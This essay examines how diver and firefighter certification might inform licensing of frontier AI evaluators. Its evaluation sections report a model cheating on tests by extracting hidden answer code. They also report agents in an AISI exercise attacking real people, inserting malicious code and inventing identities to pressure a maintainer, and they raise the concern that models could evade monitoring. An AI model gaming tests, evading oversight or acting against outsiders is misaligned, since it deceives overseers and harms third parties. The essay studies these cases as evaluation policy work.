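# Competence certification in hazardous trades as a model for licensing frontier AI evaluators

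## What AI evaluators do and what a certificate can show

Commercial divers, firefighters and crane operators commonly have to prove a minimum of competence before they work, but evaluators of frontier AI do not. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluator tests such a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or tests whether its safeguards work. The European Union has set out criteria for a qualified evaluator, but the occupation has no entrance examination. Whether evaluators should have to prove their competence first depends partly on what their work consists of, and one recent assignment gives a fair picture of it.

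### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

An evaluator begins by choosing a risk. METR's main concern is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and people can no longer stop them. Its staff think that, for current models, this risk depends more on what a model can do than on what it is inclined to do, so they tested abilities. They also had in mind a decision under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which contains a "Critical" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI systems. According to a summary by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation likewise advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access to settle first whether a result would matter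 to a decision.

Next comes the test. METR used a suite of software tasks that yields a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve to the successes and failures of each AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task by itself over many steps. In outline the curve is

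p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, b sets the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. A horizon of 11 hours therefore means an even chance of completing a task that would occupy an expert for 11 hours. It does not mean that the model ran for that long.

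The evaluator then has to draw out the model's full abilities, a step known as elicitation. Methods range from carefully worded prompts to external tools. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that evaluators may underestimate a model without good elicitation. AISI also found that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a second "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning and a guide to running it in OpenAI's own agent software.

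The results were hard to interpret because on some tasks the model exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the problem. In one, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting these attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts the test suite. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold.

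Much of the skill in this assignment is in that last step. A good programmer could run the suite, but it takes a different sort of competence to notice that a success was a stolen answer, to see how much the result depends on the scoring rule, and to look elsewhere for supporting evidence.

Evaluators finish by writing a report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks them to state what risk they tested for and what kind of user the test represents, since readers may learn little about a skilled attacker from a result for a typical user. The institute also accepts that evaluators should hold back some details, such as material on biological weapons or methods for defeating safeguards.

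Other assignments require different skills. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get past a model's safeguards. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing whose participants agreed that red-teaming has no established best practices. Some evaluators run no tests and instead review a developer's argument. METR (2026) did this with a report in which the company Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

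### Who employs evaluators and who relies on them

Developers also employ their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process that internal teams usually carry out. They first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with developing biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and evaluators test whether these work well enough for training or release to go ahead. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is below the threshold, the second stage may never start.

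Governments run their own evaluation teams. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research, and it has tested models jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart. It cannot block a release. The trade association techUK (2024) noted early in the institute's life that AISI is not a regulator and that developers decide whether to release their systems.

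The remaining evaluators work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and are called third-party evaluators because they are independent of the company whose model they test. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists more than a dozen evaluations since 2023, most of them in partnership with a developer. The latest was of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to the Forum, outsiders can check a developer's work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A developer seeking outside expertise may need a biologist or a professional hacker more than another AI researcher, so "AI evaluator" covers several occupations.

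### Four forms of occupational regulation

Governments and professions have several ways of controlling who does a job, and people often confuse them.

| Form | What it establishes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An authority knows who is doing the work, but has not tested them | A café owner in England registers with the local council before opening |
| Certification | A body has formally found that a person meets a stated standard of competence | An American car mechanic passes voluntary examinations and displays the certificate; the garage next door may hire mechanics without one |
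| Licence | The law forbids the work to anyone who lacks permission | A doctor needs one to treat patients |
| Accreditation | A body has formally found that an organisation is fit to test, certify or audit others | A laboratory that analyses hospital blood samples |

The same examination can serve for a certificate or a licence. A certificate becomes a licence when a government bars people who have not passed from doing the work. Accreditation applies to organisations rather than individuals, so an accredited laboratory may still employ a poor technician.

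### How certifiers build an examination

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published the third edition in March 2026, replacing the 2012 edition. Accreditors use the standard to decide whether a body is fit to certify people. It does not set exam questions for divers or other candidates. IAS (2026), one such accreditor, has told the certifiers it oversees to move to the new edition on a 36-month timetable.

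The standard defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" and distinguishes it from qualification, which means demonstrated education, training or work experience. A doctorate in machine learning is a qualification, but an examination has to measure competence, such as whether the holder can tell if a model solved a task or took the answer from somewhere else.

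In the full draft of the third edition, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, a certifier begins with a job analysis, a systematic study of the tasks in an occupation. Subject experts identify the tasks and the competence each one requires, and the certifier uses the list to set the content of the examination, any entry requirements and the interval between renewals. Employers, practitioners and others with a stake must all have a say, and no group may dominate. A job analysis depends on a body of knowledge, the facts and methods that practitioners agree a competent person must know. If experts disagree about how to do a task well, the job analysis can still list the task, but examiners have no agreed standard for marking answers.

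The examination may be written, oral or practical, or may consist of watching the candidate at work. Written papers are cheap and easy to score consistently. Practical tests are more like the job, but cost more and depend more on the examiner's judgement. Whatever the format, the draft calls for evidence of validity (the test measures what it should) and reliability (a candidate would get a similar score on another day or from another examiner).

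The certifier must also choose a cut score, the lowest mark that counts as a pass. Learner drivers in Britain must answer at least 43 of the 50 theory test questions correctly. The ISO draft requires certifiers to show that their pass and fail decisions are valid, but doesn't prescribe a method for setting the cut score. Many certifiers ask a panel of experts how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. A higher cut score fails more competent candidates but passes fewer incompetent ones, so the choice depends on which error does more harm.

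Several rules guard against favouritism. Whoever decides whether to grant the certificate must not have trained or examined the candidate. The draft treats selling training and certifying the trainees within one organisation as a threat to impartiality, but permits this under controls.

Certificates expire. When deciding how long they last, the certifier must consider the pace of technical change, the maturity of the field and the harm an incompetent person could do, all of which point to short intervals for AI evaluators. Renewal requires an impartial check, so a signed statement from the holder that they are still competent is not enough. The certifier can also suspend a certificate, and must withdraw it or narrow its scope if the holder does not fix the problem in time. The person must then stop advertising the certificate, but may keep working unless the law requires the certificate for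 the job.

The introduction to the ISO standard distinguishes occupations where certification is justified from those where other forms of qualification suit better. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government body, published *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*, a report on its conversations with experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. AI assurance is the British term for measuring, evaluating and reporting how trustworthy an AI system is. In every field the report covered, certification was among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and test methods. CDEI still urged an early start on discussing certification, so that a scheme could develop alongside the standards it would depend on.

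### The economic case for and against

The usual argument for minimum standards starts from buyers who cannot judge quality. The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Sellers of good cars find that price too low and leave the market, which lowers the average quality and then the price. The same happens with services when careful work costs more than careless work and looks no different to the customer. AI evaluation seems a clear case, because a weak test that misses a danger produces much the same report as a strong test of a safe model.

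A second argument is that a developer and its evaluator might both be content with a cheap, lenient test even if other people bear the consequences. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear the risks of frontier AI with little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

Evaluation can also endanger outsiders directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber security exercise in July 2026 in which staff gave AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test, refused,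 and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The incident is a good reason to care about evaluators' competence but a weaker reason to certify it. According to AISI, the settings it chose had been common practice in frontier evaluations. Examiners who wrote a test that spring based on common practice would probably have marked those settings correct.

Economists object that licensing, like any barrier to entry, reduces the number of practitioners and raises the price of their work. Milton Friedman added in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the pressure for licences tends to come from the trade itself, whose established members then sit on the boards, write the requirements and gain from keeping newcomers out. He thought certification met most of the legitimate need, since it informs customers and leaves them free to hire whom they like.

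The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous third-party assessments, and that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology remain rare. Suppose that ten equally dangerous models need testing and that unlicensed evaluators would detect the danger in six of them. If licensing left only enough evaluators to test eight models, they would need to detect the danger in three out of four to find the same six. If licensing improved their detection rate by less than that, the public would be worse off because fewer dangerous models would be found.

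Voluntary certification avoids this drawback, but it helps only where the buyer wants a good evaluator, because a developer that prefers a lenient one can hire someone without a certificate. Harm to third parties is therefore the main reason to consider a compulsory licence. Accident data are needed to tell whether licences reduce harm in practice.

### Competence, independence and access

Certifying individual evaluators does not stop a developer from influencing their conclusions or withholding relevant evidence. Either can make a competent evaluator's report unreliable.

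Developers who assess their own models are not independent. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop reported by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside evaluators are more independent, but seldom entirely so. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

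A certification scheme can include a code of conduct that might require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but the scheme cannot change the contract between their employer and the developer. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose measures that apply mostly to organisations and the terms of their engagements: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. In the same paper, they also call for an accreditation programme for auditors.

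What an audit can show also depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, based on how much non-public evidence the auditor sees and how far the auditor must rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. METR faced this limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's bad behaviour was fairly overt, which METR's staff found mildly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. If a later model behaved better, they would want to know whether it had improved or had only learned to evade the monitoring. They judged that even the most skilled tester could not establish this through ordinary testing before release, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

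## Commercial divers

In Britain, people who dive for a living need what amounts to a licence. *The Diving at Work Regulations 1997* forbid anyone to dive at work without a current certificate of medical fitness and an approved qualification that covers the job. The rules apply to welders on North Sea pipelines and, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to people who collect golf balls from ponds. HSE regulates workplace safety in Britain and decides which diving qualifications count.

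Diving is a useful comparison for AI evaluation because Britain began certifying divers while scientists were still revising the rules for bringing them safely to the surface. Death figures are also available from before and after regulation, although they are hard to interpret.

### How a diver qualifies

HSE's *List of Approved Diving Qualifications* (2025) sorts qualifications into nine classes of diving, including offshore, inshore, shellfish, media and police work. A certificate valid for one class may not be valid for another. HSE has four standards of competence for commercial divers.

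| Standard | Breathing supply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Scuba | Cylinders that the diver wears | Shellfish, scientific and media diving; simple inshore inspections |
| Surface supplied | A hose from the surface | Inshore construction and repair, to 50 metres |
| Surface supplied (top-up) | A hose from the surface | Offshore construction and repair, to 50 metres |
| Closed bell | Mixed gas; a pressurised bell carries the divers down | Offshore work below 50 metres |

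A welder who wants to repair offshore pipelines starts with a medical questionnaire, which her family doctor countersigns, and then sees a doctor whom HSE has approved to examine divers. HSE's *Careers in diving* lists conditions that may rule her out or restrict her work, including asthma, epilepsy, diabetes and panic attacks. Her medical certificate lasts for 12 months at most, and the yearly renewal includes a fitness test. If the doctor turns her down, she has 28 days to ask HSE for a review.

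Andark, a diving school near Southampton, advertises a ten-day scuba course for £2,650 in *Dive Deeper for Longer* and asks for a recreational qualification at rescue diver level. The University of Plymouth asks its students only for a beginner's qualification and ten further dives, five of them in a drysuit, according to its *Prerequisite training information*. Both courses lead to the same HSE certificate, so the schools' different entry rules matter less than the final assessment.

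That assessment covers theory and practice. HSE's *Summative assessment supported by the Internet* describes a system that every assessment organisation uses to assemble theory papers pseudo-randomly from one database of questions. This makes it harder for a school to coach candidates for a known paper. According to HSE's *Commercial diving projects inland/inshore* (2014), a qualified diver should understand diving physics and decompression, recognise the symptoms of diving illnesses, and be able to rescue and resuscitate another diver. According to Crombie's *Training and competence*, HSE more recently added an exam for all candidates on legislation and spotting hazards.

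The schools that train divers also assess them, and a school that fails many of its students may struggle to attract more. HSE limits the risk of lenient assessment by setting the standard and choosing which schools may assess. A candidate who fails can appeal within 28 days, but the appeal goes through the school's own procedure.

Our welder then takes the surface-supplied diving course and the offshore top-up, which is closer to the job. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body, expects offshore training to include decompression dives, operating a decompression chamber and working as part of the surface crew in an emergency. Few schools can provide all this. Of the twelve organisations in HSE's *Diver competence assessment organisations*, updated in March 2025, two offer the surface-supplied and top-up courses and none offers a closed bell course.

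Closed bell divers may live under pressure in a chamber for up to 28 days, travelling to and from the work site in a diving bell. Candidates must already be qualified divers before they train for this work. IDRCF's *Closed Bell Diver Training* (2021), an international standard, requires applicants to have held a surface-supplied qualification to 50 metres for a minimum period. DEEP's *HSE Closed Bell Diver Training*, a three-week course for six students, also requires them to have logged a set number of dives and hours on the bottom since qualifying for offshore work.

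IMCA proposed an assessment based on experience for offshore divers who had never taken the right course. Applicants would need at least four years offshore and 150 offshore dives, including 25 below 30 metres, and would still have to pass theoretical and practical tests. British law was more lenient towards divers who already held certificates. The 1997 Regulations accepted those issued under the previous rules, and HSE's 2025 list still includes some that date from August 1975.

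People who dive for fun need none of this. They usually train with a recreational agency such as PADI, and a dive shop may ask to see their card, but the Regulations apply only when someone is at work. If they pay an instructor or guide, the Regulations do apply, and HSE's *Recreational divers who are paying for a dive guide or instructor* calls for a plan that names a supervisor, a rescue diver and someone on the surface who can summon help. A PADI Dive Master card is voluntary for a holidaymaker, but it meets the licensing requirement for someone paid to dive in an aquarium with no risk of entanglement.

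### Contractors, supervisors and dive plans

A diver needs more than a certificate to be allowed to do a particular job. The Regulations separately require every diver to be competent to do the work safely, and HSE warns that a listed qualification does not prove competence for every task in its class. HSE's own certificates never expire, so the employer has to judge whether someone who has not dived for years is still competent.

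Each diving project must have exactly one diving contractor, usually the divers' employer, who has most of the legal duties. The contractor assesses the risks, provides enough competent people and suitable equipment, and writes a plan that includes how to recover an unconscious diver. The plan divides the project into operations small enough for one person to supervise. Clients have duties too. A harbour owner, for example, should tell the contractor about sluices or water intakes that could trap a diver.

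The contractor appoints a supervisor in writing for each operation. The supervisor must be competent and qualified in the diving technique that the team will use, so someone qualified only in scuba cannot supervise surface-supplied work. Before the dive, the supervisor checks the team's certificates, the equipment and the weather. Only the supervisor can order the dive to start, and the supervisor's safety instructions override those of anyone more senior in the company. An AI evaluation team could appoint someone with similar authority over a dangerous test.

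HSE's code of practice sets a normal minimum of five people for an inshore dive with a surface air supply: the supervisor, the working diver, a standby diver, and a tender to look after each diver's hose. Scuba normally needs four people, and a dive in a clear pool can go ahead with three. The code also limits time on the bottom to 50 minutes at 30 metres and 20 minutes at 51 metres, regardless of the diver's skill.

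A contractor may depart from these codes, but if HSE prosecutes, the contractor must show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE can therefore set out good practice in detail and still leave room for better methods.

HSE can revoke its approval of a whole qualification at any time. Its 2025 list accepts three French certificates only if they date from 14 June 2024 or earlier. A doctor can also revoke an individual diver's medical certificate on medical grounds. But the Regulations contain no disciplinary procedure for striking off a careless diver. HSE's published list of invalidated certificates covers lost or stolen cards.

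Forgery is another problem. IMCA's *Diving certificate forgeries discovered* (2023) reports that staff checking membership applications noticed false serial numbers on certificates with HSE's logo. In April 2026, HSE (2026) prosecuted a recreational instructor who had falsified a medical certificate and used it to look for work. The court fined him £700 and ordered him to pay £2,620 in costs. Employers can ask HSE by email whether a diver's card is genuine.

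### Decompression tables

A diver breathes air at the pressure of the surrounding water, which makes extra nitrogen dissolve in the body. If the diver comes up too fast, the nitrogen forms bubbles and causes decompression illness, or "the bends", which can lead to joint pain, paralysis or death. Every diver who goes below a modest depth therefore needs to know how slowly to ascend.

The physiologist John Scott Haldane published the first widely used answer in 1908, with Arthur Boycott and Guybon Damant. They had put goats under pressure in a chamber and watched for signs of the bends, such as holding up a sore leg. Goats that had spent hours at two atmospheres could return to normal pressure without harm. Haldane concluded that the body could tolerate absolute pressure being halved. Absolute pressure is the pressure of the water plus the pressure of the atmosphere above it.

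He then had to estimate how much gas a diver had absorbed. He pictured the body as five "tissues" that fill at different speeds. They were a mathematical convenience and did not correspond to particular organs. For each one,

P = P₀ + (P_d − P₀)(1 − 2^(−t/T))

where P is the gas pressure in the tissue, P₀ is its pressure at the surface, P_d is the pressure at depth, t is the time spent there and T is the half-time, the time the tissue takes to close half the remaining gap.

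A diver who spends 20 minutes at 30 metres is under about four atmospheres of pressure. The fastest tissue, with a half-time of five minutes, reaches about 3.8 atmospheres after four half-times. The diver can ascend only to half that pressure, 1.9 atmospheres, and so must make a first stop at about 9 metres. A tissue with a half-time of 20 minutes has reached only 2.5 atmospheres and would allow an ascent to 2.5 metres. The fastest tissue therefore determines the depth of the first stop, and the slower ones determine how long the diver waits nearer the surface.

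Later researchers changed much of this. In the 1930s, US Navy scientists found that fast tissues tolerated more than a halving of pressure. Others added slower tissues to the model to make long dives safer. In 1965 the Navy doctor Robert Workman replaced the fixed ratios with limits that varied with depth. A few years later, ultrasound revealed bubbles in divers who felt well, which was evidence against the theory's assumption that a safe ascent produced none.

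Examiners could still test whether a diver used the current table correctly, for instance by rounding a 49-metre dive up to the 51-metre row, as HSE's code requires. They could also test skills that hardly depended on the theory, such as switching to reserve gas, operating a chamber or coping with a flooded mask. David Elliott, a doctor who reviewed diving contractors for the oil company Shell, called a flooded mask the most common cause of diving deaths, because it so often happens to someone already dealing with another problem. A pass showed that the diver could follow the agreed procedure, but did not show that the procedure was right.

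Unsettled decompression theory seems to have caused few of the deaths. In *Situation Report Covering Diving in the Off-Shore Industry in the North Sea*, Warner analysed the fatal accidents he knew of as Britain's Chief Inspector of Diving and found that inadequate decompression schedules had contributed to none of them.

Divers also found out fairly quickly when a table was wrong, because the bends usually appear within hours. They must record each case in their logbooks. HSE reports that its limits on bottom time significantly reduced the bends, and this improvement came from changing the rule for everyone without making any diver more skilful. Slower damage, such as the bone destruction that diving can cause over years, was harder to detect. Norway eventually appointed a commission to investigate the health of divers who had worked in the North Sea between 1965 and 1990. AI evaluators may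 get even less feedback than those divers did, since a dangerous ability that a test misses may not cause visible harm until someone uses it.

### The North Sea and the first training standards

The discovery of North Sea oil created a sudden demand for divers. A minister estimated in Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, that about 80 had worked there in 1971 and 1,000 to 1,200 in 1976. About half of those working in 1976 dived below 100 metres. As deaths mounted, the government announced its first offshore diving regulations in July 1974, and they were due to take effect on 1 January 1975 (Hansard, 1974).

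Britain published a training standard for air diving in 1975 and one for mixed gas in 1976. Warner explained that both specified what a diver had to be able to do by the end of the course. He had written to some American diving schools to say that their courses fell short. Their graduates were "extremely knowledgeable", in his view, but most had too little experience of open water, depth and pressure. In the United States they would generally spend several years as apprentices, whereas North Sea employers often put them straight to work, so a qualification that was adequate at home could be dangerous there.

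The 1981 rules kept this emphasis on practice. According to Warner, a candidate for the bell diving course needed at least 12 months' operational experience as an air diver. To meet the standard, the candidate then had to make dives to at least 100 metres, leave the bell a minimum number of times and complete a saturation dive, in which the diver stays under pressure long enough for the body to absorb all the gas it can.

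### Death rates before and after regulation

Two sets of figures cover the years around the first regulations. Elliott gave deaths and estimated diver numbers for the whole north-west European continental shelf, and the rates below come from those figures. British ministers gave Parliament death rates for the UK sector alone, in Hansard (1974) and Hansard (1978).

| Year | Deaths and divers, whole shelf (Elliott) | Deaths per 1,000 divers, whole shelf | Deaths per 1,000 divers, UK sector (Hansard) |
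|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3 of 200 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 1972 | – | – | 2.5 |
| 1973 | – | – | 4.0 |
| 1974 | 10 of 800 | 12.5 | 5.0 (to October) |
| 1975 | 9 of 1,000 | 9 | 6 |
| 1976 | – | – | 7 |
| 1978 | 3 of 2,500 | 1.2 | – |
| 1979 | 3 of 2,500 | 1.2 | – |
| 1980 | 0 of 2,500 | 0 | – |

The two series disagree about the first years of regulation. Elliott's rate was already falling before the rules took effect in 1975, while the ministers' rate rose for two years afterwards. Part of that rise may reflect better counting, since, according to Hansard's *Divers fatalities*, the government did not learn of every fatal offshore accident until the new rules came in.

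The numbers of divers are also doubtful. Elliott worked from the annual medicals required for North Sea work, but noted that some people who passed then worked elsewhere. The ministers' figures are inconsistent too. In 1977 the government corrected the number of UK deaths in 1971 from three to one, because it had counted two Norwegian deaths twice. Even with one death, a rate of 3.3 per 1,000 implies 300 divers, nearly four times the 80 that the minister estimated for the whole North Sea.

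The later fall is too large for these errors to explain. If Elliott's rate for 1975 had continued, about 68 divers would have died between 1978 and 1980, but only six did. Halving his estimates of the number of divers for those three years would still give 34 expected deaths. By 1984, Warner described the North Sea's fatal accident rate as fifty times better than before, though he cautioned that the numbers were small.

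Norwegian figures avoid some of these problems because they are calculated per hour instead of per person. Scandpower's *Analysis of risk in manned underwater operations* (2004) covers saturation diving in the Norwegian sector. Six divers died in 1.36 million hours under pressure between 1974 and 1983, and one died in 2.61 million hours over the next twenty years. The death rate fell from 0.44 to 0.04 per 100,000 hours. Decompression illness fell from 9.1 cases per 100,000 hours in 1979–1983 to 0.4 in 1999–2003.

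The timing is not clear evidence that regulation reduced deaths. According to Elliott, Norway adopted almost the same rules as Britain, yet its death rate in saturation diving barely changed between 1974–1978 and 1979–1983, and dropped only in the following five years. But there were only two deaths in the first period and four in the second, so chance could have hidden an earlier improvement.

No study appears to separate the effect of certification from that of other changes. The regulations that introduced training requirements also set safety rules for how contractors ran their dives. Equipment improved at about the same time. The Norwegian government's *Summary in English* of its inquiry dates the general use of suits heated with hot water to the mid-1970s. The work also changed, and by 1979 there was little exploration in the North Sea and most divers worked on construction, inspection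 and repairs. Because the rules applied to the whole industry, researchers had no similar group of uncertified divers to compare with the certified ones. Studies of crane operators and electricians come closer to such a comparison.

The causes of the accidents offer some indirect evidence. In Warner's analysis, inadequate training contributed to 16% of fatal accidents, poor supervision to 25% and equipment failure to 30%. Human error contributed to half, and better training might have prevented some of those errors, so certification might prevent more than 16% of fatal accidents. But Elliott attributed all six deaths of 1978–1980 to failures of procedure, such as a broken bell wire or a ship that drifted out of position. A diver inside the bell could have done little about either.

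Elliott thought inexperience was the most important cause of diving accidents, but he considered the training rules well written and well observed. He thought the danger came after training, when a diver picked up bad habits or took on unfamiliar work. One man who died had fifteen years' experience of deep diving on helium, but he had changed jobs and was breathing compressed air at 50 feet, beside a pipe-laying barge moving in the swell.

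## Firefighters

In the United States, a private association writes the standard of competence for firefighters, two other bodies check the agencies that run the exams, and states or individual fire departments decide whether firefighters have to pass them. No single authority decides who may fight fires, whereas Britain's certification of divers is far more centralised. A certificate for AI evaluators that started without a law behind it would be more like the American firefighting system.

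The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit that publishes fire safety codes, writes the standard. NFPA Journal (2024) traces it to 1971, when a council of national fire organisations created a board on professional qualifications. In 1972 the board set up four committees to write standards under NFPA's procedures. The firefighters' standard was NFPA 1001 for decades. Since 2024 it has been part of NFPA 1010, which also covers drivers, airport firefighters and land-based crews who fight fires on ships. Firefighter I is the entry level, and Firefighter II adds harder tasks.

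### From a standard to a score sheet

NFPA 1010 consists largely of "job performance requirements". Each one states a task, the equipment the candidate receives, the result that counts as success, and the knowledge and skills the candidate needs beforehand. The *NFPA Firefighter I Task Book* (2024), which Oregon's training department (DPSST) issues to trainees, reprints the requirement for breathing apparatus, which consists of the air cylinder, harness and mask that let a firefighter work in smoke.

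| Part | The breathing apparatus requirement, in summary |
|---|---|
| Task | Use breathing apparatus during emergency operations |
| Conditions | The candidate has the apparatus and other protective equipment |
| Required knowledge | When to wear it, its parts and limits, breathing techniques, what to do if it fails |
| Required skills | Control breathing, change cylinders, get out through narrow gaps, respond to a failure or loss of air |
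| Observable result | The candidate wears it correctly, recognises every low-air warning and leaves the hazardous area before the air runs out |

An examiner must decide what to look for before scoring whether a candidate wears breathing apparatus correctly. The Massachusetts Fire Training Council's *Fire Fighter I Certification Examination* (2025) divides the over-the-head method of putting on the apparatus into 19 steps, each worth one point. The steps include checking that the cylinder is at least 90% full, comparing the readings on two pressure gauges and testing the mask's seal. The candidate has 75 seconds from the examiner's "please begin" to the first breath from a properly sealed mask.

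The pass mark is 14 out of 19, and a candidate must complete all ten critical steps. She can lose points for where she kneels or how she lifts the harness and still pass, but if she misses the mask seal, she fails even with a score of 18. This stops a candidate from making up for a potentially fatal mistake with good marks elsewhere. An examiner who fails someone must explain the reason in writing, and the form has a separate column for a retest.

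This sheet covers only part of the requirement. Other sheets test whether the candidate can change a cylinder or escape through a hole in a wall, but an examiner still has to infer from a drill how the candidate would behave in a real fire.

Agencies that use the same standard set different pass marks. A 2023 draft from Cal Fire, California's fire agency, allows 60 seconds to put on the apparatus and check that it works. OSU Fire Service Training's *Fire Fighter 1 NFPA 1010 Skill Sheets* (2026), from Oklahoma, allows 90 seconds, but that includes putting on protective clothing. Massachusetts tests clothing separately with a one-minute limit, but meeting the limit is not a critical step, so a candidate who exceeds it can still pass.

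The New Hampshire Fire Academy's *Firefighter I 1001.2019 Evaluation Sheet Package 2024* (2025) combines several requirements in one exercise, in which a team rides to a building fire, sets up a water supply, enters, puts out the fire and rescues a firefighter. This is closer to the job than a series of separate drills, but examiners may find it harder to tell who deserves credit for the team's success. Each candidate should expect about 90 minutes of active testing.

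Physical skills suit a checklist because the examiner can see them. For mental work such as inspecting a building, an annex that NFPA drafted in 2023 for a related standard suggests having candidates explain their reasoning aloud while an examiner compares it with a list of expected answers. The same method would suit an AI evaluator deciding whether a model had cheated, provided examiners agreed on the expected answers.

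### Who accredits and who compels

Two bodies accredit the agencies that certify American firefighters: the National Board on Fire Service Professional Qualifications, known as Pro Board, and the International Fire Service Accreditation Congress (IFSAC). According to Mass Insider (2025), Pro Board spent 18 months reviewing training, examination design and testing in Massachusetts before it renewed the state's accreditation for more than 40 levels of qualification.

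The review matters because the Massachusetts Firefighting Academy, which trains recruits, is also the operational arm of the Massachusetts Fire Training Council, which certifies them. For most certificates, though, the council lets candidates learn wherever they like and then tests them all in the same way. Oregon relies more on a recruit's own department. A firefighter who holds the certificate or has state approval watches the recruit perform each task and initials the task book. A fire chief who has neither cannot sign.

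*National Fire Protection Association Report* (2023), a committee draft of NFPA 1010, recommends using examiners who did not teach the skill being tested, but only "where practical". In a small department, the instructor may be the only available examiner. The draft also calls for firefighters to keep their skills current, and lets the local authority decide how they should show it.

Accreditors can make agencies adopt a new standard without waiting for a legislature. Alabama Fire College's *NFPA 1010 Standards Consolidation* explains that the college had to adopt the 2024 standard in full by 1 June 2026 because both bodies accredit it. Laws can fall years behind. Federal shipyard rules require employers to follow NFPA's standard for live-fire training, but specify the 2002 edition. J. J. Keller (2022), a compliance publisher, listed that edition as the legal requirement when the current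 one dated from 2018. A licensing law for AI evaluators that named one edition of a testing standard could go out of date even sooner.

Accreditation does not make a certificate compulsory. Texas requires paid municipal firefighters, but not volunteers, to hold a certificate from a state commission. A Texas firefighters' association runs its own scheme, set out in *Minimum Standards for Firefighter Certification* (2022), with written and practical examinations. The Illinois State Fire Marshal added NFPA 1010 to the state's certification rules from January 2025. That change determines what Illinois examiners test, but not whether a department may send an uncertified person to a fire.

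Training and testing requirements also vary by state. Indiana's *Firefighter Curriculum* allows 150 hours for classes, practice and examinations, and recommends one evaluator for every four candidates in practical tests. The Utah Valley University standard for Utah includes a written examination, practical tests, a skills examination within the candidate's own department and live-fire requirements. North Carolina offers a training certificate short of full certification. According to the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal, holders can upgrade later by taking a 100-question written test and a practical test on a selection from 31 skills.

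An intermediate certificate makes sense where departments depend on volunteers, who must fit training around another job. NFPA's committee acknowledged that meeting its standard might take considerable resources, and said it did not mean to imply that poorer departments could not respond to emergencies. A rural department that turned away everyone without full certification might have too few people to send.

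### How training killed firefighters

On 26 January 1982, firefighters in Boulder, Colorado, used an abandoned wooden shed to practise searching a smoky building. According to Fire Engineering's *Two Fire Fighters Are Killed At 'Routine' Training Session*, the lieutenant in charge had 14 years' service but had never been directly involved in a fire training exercise. He made smoke by wetting tyres with petrol and solvent and burning them. A former member of the department recalled in FireRescue1 that nobody had ever used the word "fire" when discussing the drill.

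Two crews finished safely. While the third was inside, the shed reached flashover, when almost everything combustible in a space ignites at once. Scott Smith, 21, who had been in the department for three months, and William Duran, 30, who had been in it for eight years, died.

The city hired an engineer, David Demers, to investigate. He considered the most important factor to be the ceiling, which was made of low-density fibreboard and burned extremely fast. Senior officers had looked over the building a few days before the drill without noticing the fibreboard. One firefighter recognised it on the day while practising cutting a hole in the roof, but the drill continued.

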